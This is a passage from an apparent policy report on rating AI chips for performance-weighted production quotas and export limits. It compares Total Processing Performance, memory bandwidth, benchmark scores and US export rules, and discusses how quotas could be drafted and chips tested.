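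Rated 8-bit speed therefore seems to reflect real capability for both training and inference. Rated 4-bit speed mostly does for inference but is less useful as a measure for training. The extra speed credited for skipping zeros is the least useful, because developers benefit only if they force half the numbers in a matrix to zero, and few large training runs do so. That makes it easy to defend TPP's rule of counting only dense speed.

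### Choosing a rating for a quota

A regulator could rate every chip in one fixed format, take its highest TPP, or average its speeds in several formats. The table compares these choices in H100-equivalents. The last column is a simple average of the chip's speed relative to the H100's at 16, 8 and 4 bits, treating the H100's 4-bit speed as equal to its 8-bit speed. The average uses Rubin's lower 4-bit figure.

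| Chip | Dense 16-bit speed | Highest TPP | Average of three formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| H100 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B200 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| B300 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Rubin | 4.0 | 8.8 | 10.2 |

A fixed 16-bit rating is the simplest option and works well for comparisons with older chips, but it is also the easiest to get around. A quota of one million H100-equivalents would allow about 247,000 Rubins if chips were rated at 16 bits, but only 113,000 if they were rated by their highest TPP. Nvidia designed Rubin without any quota, and under one it could shift even more silicon from 16-bit to 8-bit circuits. A chip with no 16-bit matrix units would use almost none of the quota, yet its owner could train models in 8 bits. A fixed 8-bit rating would prevent this, but makers could then do what Nvidia did with the B300 and add only 4-bit speed.

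Using a chip's highest TPP prevents this kind of substitution, because weakening one format doesn't help the maker if another stays fast. But TPP weights each operation by its bit length, so a maker can supply 1,000 trillion operations per second at 16 bits or 4,000 trillion at 4 bits for the same TPP. If developers learn to train as well with 4-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, the same quota will allow up to four times as much useful arithmetic. Makers could also move to shorter formats. In 2025 Microsoft published BitNet b1.58 2B4T, a model with two billion parameters, nearly all of which are −1, 0 or 1. A chip built for such models could replace multiplication with addition and subtraction, but TPP counts only multiply-and-add steps.

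A weighted average would be less sensitive to a single unusual format. But companies could lobby over the weights, since each would want a low weight for the format in which its chips are fastest. Makers could also lower the average by reducing a chip's speed in a format that customers no longer need. Without its 16-bit speed, Rubin would fall from 10.2 H100-equivalents to 8.8. A rating based on the time a chip takes to finish a fixed mix of work would be worse, because one slow format can greatly lower the whole score. That suits buyers, but under a quota makers want a low score.

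The highest TPP seems the best of these choices, provided the regulator can add new kinds of arithmetic and change the weights as evidence on low-precision training improves. The regulator would also have to stop relying on manufacturers' published specifications. A company that pays for each unit of rated speed has a reason to understate a chip's clock speed or leave a format out of the data sheet, then tell its largest customers how to use the undeclared speed.

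American officials have already moved in this direction for exports. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), chips with a TPP below 21,000 can qualify for case-by-case review for sale to China if they also meet a limit on memory bandwidth. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment, and the exporter must explain any change in the model's specifications since launch. The rule names AMD's MI325X as a qualifying chip. Its dense 16-bit speed is 1,307 trillion operations per second, so its TPP is about 20,900, less than 1% below the limit, and a slightly higher clock speed would disqualify it.

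## Rating a chip by memory, networking and measured work

Total Processing Performance (TPP) counts the operations a chip could perform if it never had to wait for data. In practice, chips spend a lot of time waiting for data from their own memory and from other chips, and how long they wait depends on the job. Two chips with the same TPP can therefore do very different amounts of useful work.

### The roofline model

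Engineers estimate the effect of memory with a formula called the roofline model:

attainable speed = the lower of (peak speed) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

"Operations per byte" is the number of calculations the chip does with each byte it fetches from memory. Attainable speed rises with this number until it reaches the chip's peak. SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications* lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second and 3.35 TB/s of memory bandwidth. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 591, so a job that does fewer than 591 operations on each byte leaves some arithmetic units idle.

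A language model works in two stages, which fall on opposite sides of that line. It first processes all the tokens of a user's prompt together, then generates its answer one token at a time. A model with 70 billion parameters at one byte each just fits in an H100's 80 GB. It needs about two operations per parameter for each token, or 140 billion operations per token. With a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the chip fetches each parameter once and uses it 1,000 times, which makes 2,000 operations per byte. The chip's arithmetic speed is then the limit, and processing the prompt takes at least 0.07 seconds.

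To generate the answer, the chip has to fetch all 70 GB again for every token, and it does only two operations per byte. Memory speed therefore limits it to 6.7 trillion operations per second, 0.3% of its peak, and a 1,000-token answer takes 21 seconds.

Operators avoid much of this waste by answering many users at once, because a parameter fetched once can serve all of them. In this example the H100 reaches its peak at about 295 users. *token economics* (jianyuh, 2026) gives a similar figure of roughly 300, and about 2,400 for a model that uses only an eighth of its parameters on each token. But the chip also stores the tokens so far in every conversation, and users can't share those. Long conversations therefore fill the memory well before the arithmetic units are busy.

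### What the H20's rating missed

Nvidia designed the H20 around American limits that ignored memory. The chip has 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, but its original version has 96 GB of memory and 4 TB/s of bandwidth, both about a fifth more than the H100's. The table applies the roofline model to the 70-billion-parameter example and leaves out the stored context.

| Task | H100 (tokens per second) | H20 (tokens per second) | H20 relative to H100 |
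|---|---|---|---|
| Processing 1,000-token prompts | 14,100 | 2,100 | 0.15 |
| Generating for 1 user | 48 | 57 | 1.19 |
| Generating for 32 users | 1,530 | 1,830 | 1.19 |
| Generating for 128 users | 6,130 | 2,110 | 0.35 |

The H20 generates tokens faster than the H100 until about 44 users share the chip. Stored context can extend this lead. Suppose each conversation holds 2,000 tokens at 0.16 MB per token, which is about right for Meta's Llama 3 model of this size at 8 bits. After loading the model, a single H100 has room for 30 conversations and generates about 1,250 tokens per second, while an H20 has room for 79 and generates about 2,100. Operators usually spread a model over several chips, which leaves more room for context on each and reduces or removes the H20's advantage.

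Under a quota based on arithmetic speed, a maker could use ten H100-equivalents of allowance for ten H100s or for 66 H20s. The two groups process prompts at about the same total speed and have about the same peak arithmetic speed for training. But with 32 users on each chip, the H20s generate almost eight times as many tokens. They would also need 66 large dies and nearly eight times as much HBM, so nobody would choose them today to save money. A tight quota would make them much more attractive. American officials extended export controls to the H20 in April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, and partly loosened the rules later that year.

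A regulator can't fix the problem by adding a constant correction for memory. In Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, memory bandwidth doubled about every 4.1 years while arithmetic speed doubled every 2.3, so chips had steadily less bandwidth for each operation. Since the H100, Nvidia has reversed this trend for 16-bit numbers but not for 8-bit ones.

### Networking

Large models don't fit on one chip, and the links between chips are slower than memory. An H100 exchanges data with the other seven chips in its server at 450 GB/s and with other servers at 400 gigabits, or 50 GB, per second. It can read its own memory about seven times as fast as it can receive data from another chip in its server, and 67 times as fast as from another server. The roofline formula also applies to links. To stay fully busy at 8-bit precision, an H100 has to do about 4,400 operations on each byte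 that arrives from within its server and about 40,000 on each byte from outside.

Latency, the delay before data arrives, is another limit. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* reports that memory bandwidth rises two- to threefold with each generation of Nvidia's chips, while memory latency has not improved. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, combines arithmetic, memory bandwidth, network bandwidth and latency in one model, then searches for the arrangement of chips that gives each user the fastest answers at a given cost.

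Networking is hard to include in a chip's rating because much of it belongs to the server. Nvidia's page of MLPerf benchmark results compares a rack of 72 GB200s, which are closely related to the B200, with a server of eight B200s. The rack produced 8% fewer tokens per chip when running DeepSeek's R1 model and 5% more when running OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. These tests measure total output, but the larger group matters more when each user wants a fast answer. A fair credit for networking would therefore depend on how quickly customers need answers.

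### Utilisation in training

Training resembles prompt processing, since the chips work on many tokens at once and arithmetic speed is usually the main limit. The chips still run well below their peak speed because they spend time exchanging results, moving data and restarting after failures. Developers measure this with utilisation, which is the number of operations the model's mathematics requires divided by the number the chips could have done at peak speed in the same time.

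The speeds Meta reported for Llama 3 are 38% to 43% of the H100's 16-bit peak. The 8-bit speed it reported for Llama 4 Behemoth is about 20% of the H100's 8-bit peak. The cloud company CoreWeave claims to reach more than 50% of peak on Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, and puts typical public results at 35% to 45%. Poorly tuned work can reach only 10% to 20% of peak.

Although these differences are as large as a whole hardware generation, the speed chips achieve is a flawed way to rate them, because utilisation depends on the developer and the model as well as the chip. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* says that a model designed for Nvidia's Hopper might not make full use of AMD's chips, or even of Nvidia's Blackwell. If a treaty rated chips by achieved speed, a company with bad software would get a larger allowance and could then fix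 the software. Raising utilisation from 38% to 43% would give 13% more training from the same hardware.

### Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index

In November 2026 Epoch AI proposed the Inference Performance Index, a rating that includes memory and networking without measuring every chip (Li 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). According to a Russian account, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), the index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when it runs AI agents, which are models that use tools to work through long tasks. Each request comes with 262,000 tokens of context already stored, and the chip processes about 1,000 new ones. The estimate uses the chip's arithmetic speed, memory capacity and bandwidth, the speed of the links between chips, and support for short number formats.

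That workload is very demanding on memory. At 0.16 MB per token, one agent's context would take up 43 GB, more than half of an H100's memory, and the chip would have to read all of it for each token it generates. Newer models store context more compactly, so the real figure is often much lower, but an agent's context still needs far more memory than a short chat.

On the index, one GB300 (the B300 in its 72-chip rack) counts as eight H200s. It has only about 2.5 times the H200's 8-bit speed, twice its memory and 1.7 times its memory bandwidth. The rest of the gain presumably comes from 4-bit arithmetic, which the H200 lacks, and from faster links that connect more chips.

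This explains most of the gap Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* between 4.6-fold growth in agent capacity (90% range 4.2 to 5.1) and 2.6-fold growth in 8-bit capacity. Both figures compare all the AI chips sold up to the second quarter of 2026 with all those sold up to a year earlier. By mid-2026 Nvidia's Blackwell chips, including the B200 and B300 families, made up 50% of 8-bit capacity but 73% of agent capacity. Per unit of 8-bit speed, they therefore provided about 2.7 times as much agent capacity as all the other chips.

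The index rates Nvidia's next platform, Rubin, at 2.2 times a GB300, while its 8-bit speed is about 3.5 times as high. At least for this kind of work, an 8-bit rating will therefore overstate the improvement from Blackwell to Rubin, although it understated the previous improvement to Blackwell. Epoch AI also expects growth in agent capacity to slow. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, which is less than the growth of the total.

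When Epoch AI checked the index against the Kimi K3 model, a GB300 delivered about half the predicted throughput. This wouldn't matter for a quota if every chip fell short by half, because a quota depends only on the chips' relative ratings. But the errors are unlikely to be equal, because the index leaves out the maturity of each chip's software, which differs a great deal between companies.

Another test shows a much wider gap than the index does. AA-AgentPerf, a benchmark from the firm Artificial Analysis, replays recorded coding sessions and counts how many agents a system can serve while meeting set response times. Nvidia reports that the GB300 handled up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200, and the gap per chip must be larger because a GB300 draws more power. The average context was only about 27,000 tokens, so memory capacity can't explain the whole gap. Strict response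 times probably contribute, because a chip that barely meets them can serve very few agents, which makes the ratio between a faster chip and that one very large.

### Benchmark scores

Benchmarks at least measure real work. MLCommons, the industry group behind the MLPerf benchmarks, aims to make its tests reproducible and neutral between chip designs. SemiAnalysis runs a rival benchmark called InferenceX, formerly InferenceMAX. Tom's Hardware explains that InferenceX reports both the tokens each chip produces per second and the speed each user sees, because a chip produces the most tokens when it serves many users at once, but each user then waits longer.

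The table compares the B300 with the B200, using Nvidia's page of MLPerf results for eight-chip servers and SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Chip comparison*.

| Measure | B300 relative to B200 |
|---|---|
| Dense 16-bit speed | 1.00 |
| Highest TPP | 1.50 |
| MLPerf, DeepSeek R1 | 1.20 |
| MLPerf, gpt-oss-120b | 1.20 |
| MLPerf, Qwen3-VL 235B | 0.99 |
| InferenceX, Kimi K3 at 53 tokens per second per user | 1.01 |
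| InferenceX, Kimi K3 at 98 | 1.49 |
| InferenceX, Kimi K3 at 142 | 1.17 |

Depending on the test, the B300 ranges from slightly slower than the B200 to 50% faster. Some of the spread comes from the chips and some from the test setups, since different companies built the servers and tuned the software. On most of these tests, the highest TPP seems to overrate the B300 relative to the B200, and the 16-bit rating seems to underrate it.

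Software also changes a chip's score after it leaves the factory. IT-Online's *Blackwell Ultra delivers better performance, cost savings* (2026) repeats Nvidia's claim that improvements to one of its software libraries made the GB200 up to five times as fast in four months on work that needs quick responses. SemiAnalysis confirmed that TileRT, a program written outside Nvidia that plans all of a chip's work in advance, made a server of B200s about three times as fast per user as a GB300 rack running ordinary software. SemiAnalysis reruns its tests every night to capture such changes.

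If a treaty used such scores, its members would have to decide what to do when better software triples a chip's score. They could count the chip at its new score, which would cut the number a factory may make by two-thirds. Or they could keep the old score and let the useful capacity allowed under the cap triple.

The tests also change. According to MLCommons (2026), five of the eleven data-centre tests in the April version of MLPerf's inference suite were new or updated. By November, NVIDIA (2026) was reporting results from another suite, MLPerf Endpoints. SemiAnalysis spent more than $3 million on a new InferenceX dataset because its earlier test, which used single requests of fixed length, no longer resembled what agents do. These changes help buyers, but a production limit needs a unit that stays the same from year to year.

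A worse problem is that chip makers have an incentive to manipulate the measurement. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* says that companies often submit software built specially for a benchmark, to look better than they are. Under a quota, where a low score is better, a maker could submit a slow program and give its customers a fast one, and an inspector would need excellent programmers to detect this. A peak rating is harder to fake in this way, because the inspector can count the arithmetic units and measure the clock speed.

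### Chips for one part of the job

Operators increasingly run prompt processing and token generation on separate chips, which strengthens the case for tracking hardware in more detail. *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (jianyuh, 2026) describes this as one of three optimisations that leading laboratories now combine. In the roofline example, suppose a site has ten H100s and ten H20s, serves 32 users on each chip that generates tokens, and gets requests with 1,000-token prompts and 1,000-token answers. If every chip does both stages, the site handles about 24 requests per second. If the H20s only generate tokens and the H100s do everything else, it handles about 30. The site does 28% more work with the same total FLOP/s.

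Chipmakers have begun to design chips for this division, and Nvidia's Rubin CPX, for example, is meant for processing prompts. Other companies are changing the arithmetic that chips are built around, such as the Korean company FuriosaAI, whose RNGD chip uses tensor contractions, a generalisation of matrix multiplication that lets the chip do more calculation with each piece of data it fetches.

The comparison fails for chips with a model wired into the circuit, which the start-up Taalas makes. Suppose such a chip holds a model with 8 billion parameters and generates 10,000 tokens per second (an invented figure). It performs 160 trillion operations per second, or 8% of the H100's 8-bit peak. But an H100 serving one user with the same model can't exceed about 420 tokens per second, because it has to keep fetching the parameters from memory, so the wired chip is about 24 times as fast for that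 user. The wired chip also can't train anything or run any other model, so a regulator worried about training might reasonably count it as zero.

### One rating or two caps

Simple ratings have an advantage because governments have to agree on a rating and inspectors have to check it. Epoch AI calls operations per second the single most useful measure of a chip, while acknowledging that real performance can differ from it. Even this measure can be hard to agree on. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) reports 16-bit ratings from 280 to 400 trillion operations per second for versions of Huawei's Ascend 910B. Parties that can disagree by 43% about peak speed would have far more to argue about in an index that also assumes a model, a context length and a response time.

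Capping total arithmetic speed and total memory bandwidth separately is a middle course between a rating based only on arithmetic and a full index. The 2026 American export rule already uses both measures for each chip. The next table shows how many chips of each type, in thousands, a maker could produce if each cap were set at the total for a million H100s.

| Chip | Allowed by highest TPP | Allowed by bandwidth | Allowed by both |
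|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| H200 | 1,000 | 698 | 698 |
| H20 | 6,680 | 838 | 838 |
| B200 | 440 | 419 | 419 |
| B300 | 293 | 419 | 293 |
| Rubin | 113 | 152 | 113 |

The second cap cuts the permitted number of H20s by seven-eighths and barely affects the B200. It closes the largest gap in the arithmetic rating, though it requires one more number per chip. It ignores memory capacity and networking, which Epoch AI's index includes, but a regulator can check bandwidth without choosing a workload.

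A treaty could instead set a single allowance and count each chip by its share of arithmetic or its share of bandwidth, whichever is larger. This is simpler for makers but harder on specialised chips. For example, a prompt chip might have an H100's arithmetic and a tenth of its bandwidth, and a generation chip the reverse. Two caps of 1,000 H100s each would allow 909 of each kind. A single allowance of 1,000 would count each chip as a full H100 and allow only 500 of each kind. Two caps therefore seem fairer, and they still keep both totals within the treaty's limits.

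The bandwidth cap would need to specify which memory counts. Groq's newest chip uses no HBM but reads data from memory on its own die at 150 TB/s. The chip would use none of the allowance if the cap covered only HBM, but would count as 45 H100s if it covered on-die memory, even though the chip can hold only a very small part of a large model. Counting on-die memory would also raise the ratings of ordinary AI chips, which have fast memory on the die too. The least bad rule may be to count the bandwidth of whatever memory holds the model's parameters during normal use, with a separate conversion rate for chips like Groq's.

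Whether the second cap, on bandwidth, is worthwhile depends on what the treaty is for. Arithmetic is the main limit when developers train a model on existing text, so a cap on TPP would be mostly sufficient to restrict that training. But developers also train models by having them attempt tasks and rewarding the successful attempts, which requires the models to generate enormous numbers of tokens. A treaty that didn't cap bandwidth would miss much of what makes a chip useful for this kind of training and for running agents.

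## Writing and certifying a performance-weighted quota

A performance-weighted quota limits the total rating of the chips a maker produces, not their number. If the maker produces *n*₁ chips of a model rated *r*₁, *n*₂ chips of a model rated *r*₂, and so on, the rule is:

*n*₁*r*₁ + *n*₂*r*₂ + … ≤ *Q*

*Q* is the maker's allowance for the year. With each chip counted at its highest Total Processing Performance (TPP), the table shows one way to use an allowance of 15.8 billion TPP, the total for a million H100s.

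| Chip | Number made | TPP per chip | Allowance used (billion TPP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | 100,000 | 54,000 | 5.4 |
| Rubin | 50,000 | 140,000 | 7.0 |
| H100 | 216,000 | 15,824 | 3.4 |
| Total | 366,000 | | 15.8 |

The maker could replace the H100s with 63,000 more B300s and use the same allowance. A second limit, on memory bandwidth, works the same way with bandwidth in place of TPP. The mix in the table would use 78% of the bandwidth of a million H100s.

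Weighting also removes most of the incentive to upgrade that a limit on chip numbers creates. In Feenstra's model, a firm under a unit quota minimises (*g* + λ)/*f*, where *g* is cost, λ is the quota premium and *f* is usefulness. Under a weighted quota, the firm pays the premium on each unit of rating *r*, so it minimises (*g* + λ*r*)/*f*. If the rating matches usefulness, this equals *g*/*f* + λ, and the best design is the same as without a quota. At the prices used earlier, a premium of $10,000 per H100-equivalent raises the price of an H100 to $35,000 and that of the same capacity in Google's TPU v5e chips to about $23,600, so the v5e remains the better deal.

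The rating never matches usefulness exactly, so makers would still favour any feature that helps customers without raising the rating.

### Country quotas in TPP

The United States has already written quotas in TPP, though for exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), published in the last days of the Biden administration, let 18 allies buy advanced chips fairly freely, kept earlier restrictions on China, Russia and about 20 other places, and gave every other country a quota.

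Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), a law firm's summary, puts that quota at 790 million TPP per country, or about 50,000 H100s. A country could double it by giving the American government certain assurances. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025), which lists the countries that have done so, still had no entries that January. Once a country reached its quota, officials would normally refuse further licences.

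According to the instructions reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 748*, exporters had to add up the TPP of every chip in an order and file a separate application for each country with a quota. A server with eight H100s counted as about 127,000 TPP, so a country could have bought about 6,200 such servers. Chips too slow to need a licence, such as the H20, didn't count towards the quota, so a country could have bought any number of them.

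The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 740.29 License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025) set a separate limit for small buyers, who needed no licence below 26.9 million TPP a year, or 1,700 H100s. Purchases from all exporters counted towards the limit, and an exporter couldn't know how much a customer had bought elsewhere, so the customer had to certify that it was below the limit and tell the bureau when it reached it. Exporters had to give notice before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP, about 200 H100s. The rule treated a company and its ultimate parent as one buyer, so a large firm couldn't multiply its limit by creating subsidiaries.

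The country quota limited exports less than it appeared to. Only licensed exports seem to have counted against it, so 30 small buyers who needed no licence could together have imported more than a country's whole quota in a single year. Data-centre companies that passed a security review had allocations separate from the country's, as the bureau explained in *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). A summary by another law firm, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, says that one type of approved company could buy the equivalent of up to 320,000 advanced chips through 2027. That is more than six times a country's ordinary quota.

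The other type, with headquarters in an allied country, had no fixed TPP limit but could place at most 25% of its computing power in the middle group of countries and at most 7% in any one of them. These percentages restrict where the chips go but let the total grow as fast as the company does.

### The industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members earn more than 99% of the American chip industry's revenue, objected to the rule in detail. Several of its complaints would apply equally to a production quota.

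One concern was that officials would count the same silicon repeatedly. A wafer may leave a foundry in one country, go to a second for packaging and reach a server factory in a third. In the association's example, silicon with a capacity of 0.9 million TPP uses up 2.7 million TPP of quota along the way. Perkins Coie says shipments for manufacturing were exempt from the country quotas, but the exemption generally covered only chips from designers the bureau had approved or authorised.

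For chips from other designers, a companion rule barred foundries and packaging companies from relying on the designer's specifications. The association pointed out that these companies would then have no way to calculate the TPP. This is a serious problem for applying a weighted quota early in production, because a foundry can count its wafers but may not know how fast the finished chips will be.

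The association also argued that the small-buyer limit was already out of date. Some of its members had seen the TPP of their products rise almost fourfold in two years and expected further doublings or triplings. A limit that allows 1,700 H100s allows only about 190 Rubins. But those two quantities have the same total TPP, and a quota in TPP is meant to treat them alike. The complaint makes more sense for an exemption, because if ordinary data centres keep growing, a fixed exemption covers fewer of them each year and officials have to review more harmless sales.

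The quotas were barely tested, because the bureau announced that it would not enforce the rule. Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, reports that the bureau was then asked which older requirements still applied, and confirmed that advanced chips still needed a licence if the buyer or its parent company had its headquarters in China or another restricted country. The rule remains in the published regulations. In June 2026, eCFR's *§ 742.6 Regional stability* still showed a worldwide licence requirement, and in August CustomsMobile still had the instructions for calculating a country's TPP.

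### Half of American sales

The January 2026 rule on sales to China covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. It limits the volume of those sales to 50% of American sales.

The Bureau of Industry and Security describes that 50% in two ways. The rule's introduction compares shipments to China with "the total product shipped" to American customers, which sounds like a count of chips. The legally operative clause compares the *aggregate TPP* exported to China or Macau with the aggregate TPP shipped to customers in the United States, so the unit is TPP. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, nevertheless describes the limit as half the number of each chip bought for use in the United States.

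For a single model, the two readings give the same answer, because every H200 has the same TPP. They differ only if an application pools different models. Suppose a maker has sold 2,000 chips in the United States, 1,000 rated at 20,000 TPP and 1,000 at 5,000. Under a cap of half the units, it could export 1,000 of the faster model, equal to 80% of the total TPP it sold in the United States. Under a cap of half the TPP, it could export only 625. The clause refers to "the same" commodities, so the bureau may not allow pooling at all.

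The limit is based on American sales from the model's launch until the date of the application. CNAS estimates that Nvidia has sold two million H200s, about 85% of them to American customers, so China could buy 850,000. Adding AMD's MI325X brings the total to about 890,000 H200-equivalents, or 14 billion TPP, which is 18 times the 2025 quota for a country in the middle group. CNAS expects the total to stay near that level because American customers have moved on to newer chips. If officials also allowed every other chip that meets the technical limits, the total would rise to 2.3 million H200-equivalents.

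Limiting a chip's sales in China to half its American sales has the advantage of excluding chips designed only for China, such as Nvidia's H20, because they have no American sales. But a limit defined as a share of other sales can't serve as a production cap, since it grows whenever those sales do.

### A limit of 75,000 chips per buyer

Officials have also discussed a simpler limit, under which each Chinese company could buy up to 75,000 H200s, with AMD's MI325 chips counting towards the same limit, according to Bloomberg's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026). PC Gamer's *In yet another twist in the US-China chip export fiasco* adds that 75,000 is reportedly half of what Alibaba and ByteDance had told Nvidia they wanted, and that shipments to China could reach a million chips in total.

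The reports give no conversion rate, so an MI325 apparently counts the same as an H200. The difference in their total processing performance (TPP) grows with the number of chips ordered.

| Order | TPP per chip | Total (billion TPP) |
|---|---|---|
| 75,000 H200s | 15,824 | 1.19 |
| 75,000 MI325Xs | 20,912 | 1.57 |
| 56,800 MI325Xs | 20,912 | 1.19 |

A buyer that ordered only AMD chips would therefore get 32% more TPP than one that ordered only Nvidia's. To treat the two buyers equally, the limit on AMD's chip would have to be 56,800.

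That error is small compared with what a plain chip count would allow. If Rubin chips were eligible, 75,000 of them would carry almost nine times the TPP of the same number of H200s. The January rule prevents this by excluding any chip with a TPP of 21,000 or more, so no buyer could get more than 1.58 billion TPP from 75,000 chips. Together, the two rules work like a chip quota with a limit on each chip's performance, and officials can add up purchases without looking up TPP ratings.

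The definition of a buyer is a bigger weakness. PC Gamer reports that very large Chinese companies will probably apply as several customers, so a few firms could still end up with most of the chips. The 2025 small-buyer rule avoided this by counting everything against the ultimate parent company.

### Drafting a quota for production

A production quota needs a cutoff below which a chip doesn't count. If a treaty's only cutoff were the 4,800 TPP used in the American export rules, a maker could produce unlimited chips at 4,799 TPP, and four of them would have a higher combined TPP than an H100. A much lower cutoff would make the quota cover ordinary graphics cards. One solution is to count every chip with high-bandwidth memory, whatever its TPP, and apply a fairly low cutoff to the others.

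A chip above the cutoff should count against the quota at its full rating, not just the excess. Otherwise an H100 would count for only 11,024 TPP, and a maker could get more computing power from the same quota by building many chips just above the cutoff.

Small makers and research groups might also get an exemption, similar to the one for small buyers. It would need the same parent-company rule, plus a limit on the combined output of all exempt makers. Without that limit, a thousand exempt makers with 26.9 million TPP each could together produce the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s.

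#### When a chip counts

The treaty should count each chip against the quota only once, to avoid the repeated counting that the Semiconductor Industry Association described. The final test is the natural point to count it, because the package is complete and its speed can be measured. Announced specifications can still change before then, as Rubin's memory bandwidth did.

The treaty also has to say which rating applies if the regulator changes the weights. If a chip model keeps its first rating for life, makers have a reason to go on producing old models with favourable ratings. If the new rating applies immediately, a maker may exceed its quota because of wafers it started months earlier. Applying new ratings only to wafers started after the announcement seems fairest, though the notice would have to be short enough to prevent a rush of wafer starts.

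The treaty also has to specify who holds the allowance, since different companies may design, make and test a chip. The designer is probably the best choice because it knows the design and decides what to order. The company that runs the final test could then release chips only if the designer had enough allowance left to cover them. Inspectors could compare the records of the two companies, which have different interests.

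#### Dividing the total among makers

The 2025 framework granted licences until a country's quota ran out. The Semiconductor Industry Association warned that companies would apply early and for more than they needed, partly to block competitors, and that a single large cloud company could use up a country's whole quota. Applicants had to attach a purchase order, but this was weak protection because the order could be conditional on getting the licence. Every country in the middle group received the same amount regardless of population, which the association illustrated by contrasting India with Luxembourg.

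A production quota could instead follow each company's past output, as Japan's car quotas did. The choice of unit would again affect each company's share. If one company made a million H100s last year and another made a million H20s, dividing the quota by number of chips would give each company half, while dividing it by TPP would give the first company 87%. Dividing by TPP fits a weighted quota better, but it protects whichever company was ahead when the quota began.

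An auction would give newcomers a chance, and governments, rather than makers, would collect the quota premium. At $10,000 per H100-equivalent, an allowance of a million would raise $10 billion a year. Makers could also trade allowances, since all allowances would use the same unit. For example, a company that made one fewer Rubin could sell enough allowance for almost nine H100s. Trading would move production to the companies that could use the allowance most profitably, which might leave only one or two makers. Negotiators might therefore want a treaty to limit the share that any one company can hold.

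#### Carry-over and replacements

Chipmakers can't hit an exact total every year, because yields vary and customers cancel orders. Letting them carry some unused allowance forward would reduce the pressure to build unwanted chips at the end of the year. Unlimited carry-over would be dangerous, because a country that used 60% of its allowance for three years could produce 220% of a normal year's amount in the fourth, the kind of sudden expansion that Scher and colleagues want their treaty to prevent. Limiting carry-over to, say, 5% of a year's allowance would cover most shortfalls.

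A yearly limit allows some bunching even without carry-over. Under the 2025 rule, a small buyer could have received 1,700 H100s on 31 December and another 1,700 on 1 January.

A quota also needs a rule for replacing failed chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association complained that a one-for-one replacement could count against a country's quota even though it added no computing power. A production quota could restore the allowance once inspectors had seen the failed chip destroyed. The amount restored should equal the old chip's rating, because otherwise an owner could replace a failed H100 with a more powerful Rubin without using any extra allowance.

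### Who tests the chips

A performance-weighted quota depends on ratings that someone must verify. Under the January 2026 rule, independent American laboratories do this. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires them to test in the United States and to have no financial stake in the exporter or the buyer. A laboratory must confirm that a chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, connection speed and packaged memory are "at or below" the figures in the application. The laboratory, not the exporter, chooses the sample from each batch. The bureau can disqualify a laboratory at any time, and exporters that use it must then find another.

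However, the exporter apparently chooses the laboratory, and a laboratory that finds problems may lose customers. Assigning laboratories at random and paying them from a common fund would remove that pressure. CNAS suggests that testing must take place in the United States partly so that the government can collect a 25% tariff when the chips are imported, which may get around a constitutional ban on taxing exports.

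Rival governments would hardly accept laboratories from only one country. A treaty could require two laboratories, chosen by different governments, to test the same chips. If their results differed, the higher rating could apply until the laboratories found the reason.

The January rule also requires exporters to make some promises that no laboratory can verify, such as certifying that sales to China won't take foundry capacity away from American customers. CNAS argues that exporters can't credibly certify this while advanced manufacturing and memory are sold out. A treaty should base its certificates on facts that an inspector can check, such as the number of chips and their speed.

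### Testing a sample

Running a program on a chip shows only a minimum for its peak speed, but a quota needs a maximum. The laboratory must therefore calculate the peak from the design and confirm the details on real chips. The H100's usual TPP assumes a clock of 1.83 billion cycles per second. If the sample also ran reliably at 1.98 billion, the clock speed implied by one of Nvidia's data sheets, its TPP would be 8% higher, at about 17,100.

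The treaty would have to state which clock speed counts. The highest speed that the chip's firmware permits is a reasonable choice, because owners can later improve the cooling to reach it. The January rule also makes exporters declare the chip's power consumption at its maximum TPP. Laboratories can use this figure to check the declared performance, since a chip that draws much more power than declared is probably also doing more work.

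A laboratory needs to test only a small sample of chips. If a share *p* of the chips in a large batch is faster than declared, a random sample of *n* chips misses all of them with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The table shows how many chips the laboratory must test for a 95% chance of finding at least one that is faster than declared.

| Share of chips faster than declared | Chips to test |
|---|---|
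| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

The size of the batch hardly matters. Testing the first chip would reveal a false rating for a whole model, provided the test can detect it. Missing a few fast chips would also do little harm, because if 1% of a batch had twice the declared speed, the batch's total TPP would be only 1% above the declared total. The greater risk is that a maker keeps the fast chips out of the batch, so inspectors need to compare the number of chips offered for testing with the number of good dies.

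### Chips with circuits switched off

Nearly every large AI chip, including the H100 and the H20, has some circuits switched off. A regulator can rate such a chip by the circuits that work when the chip leaves the factory or by all the circuits on the die.

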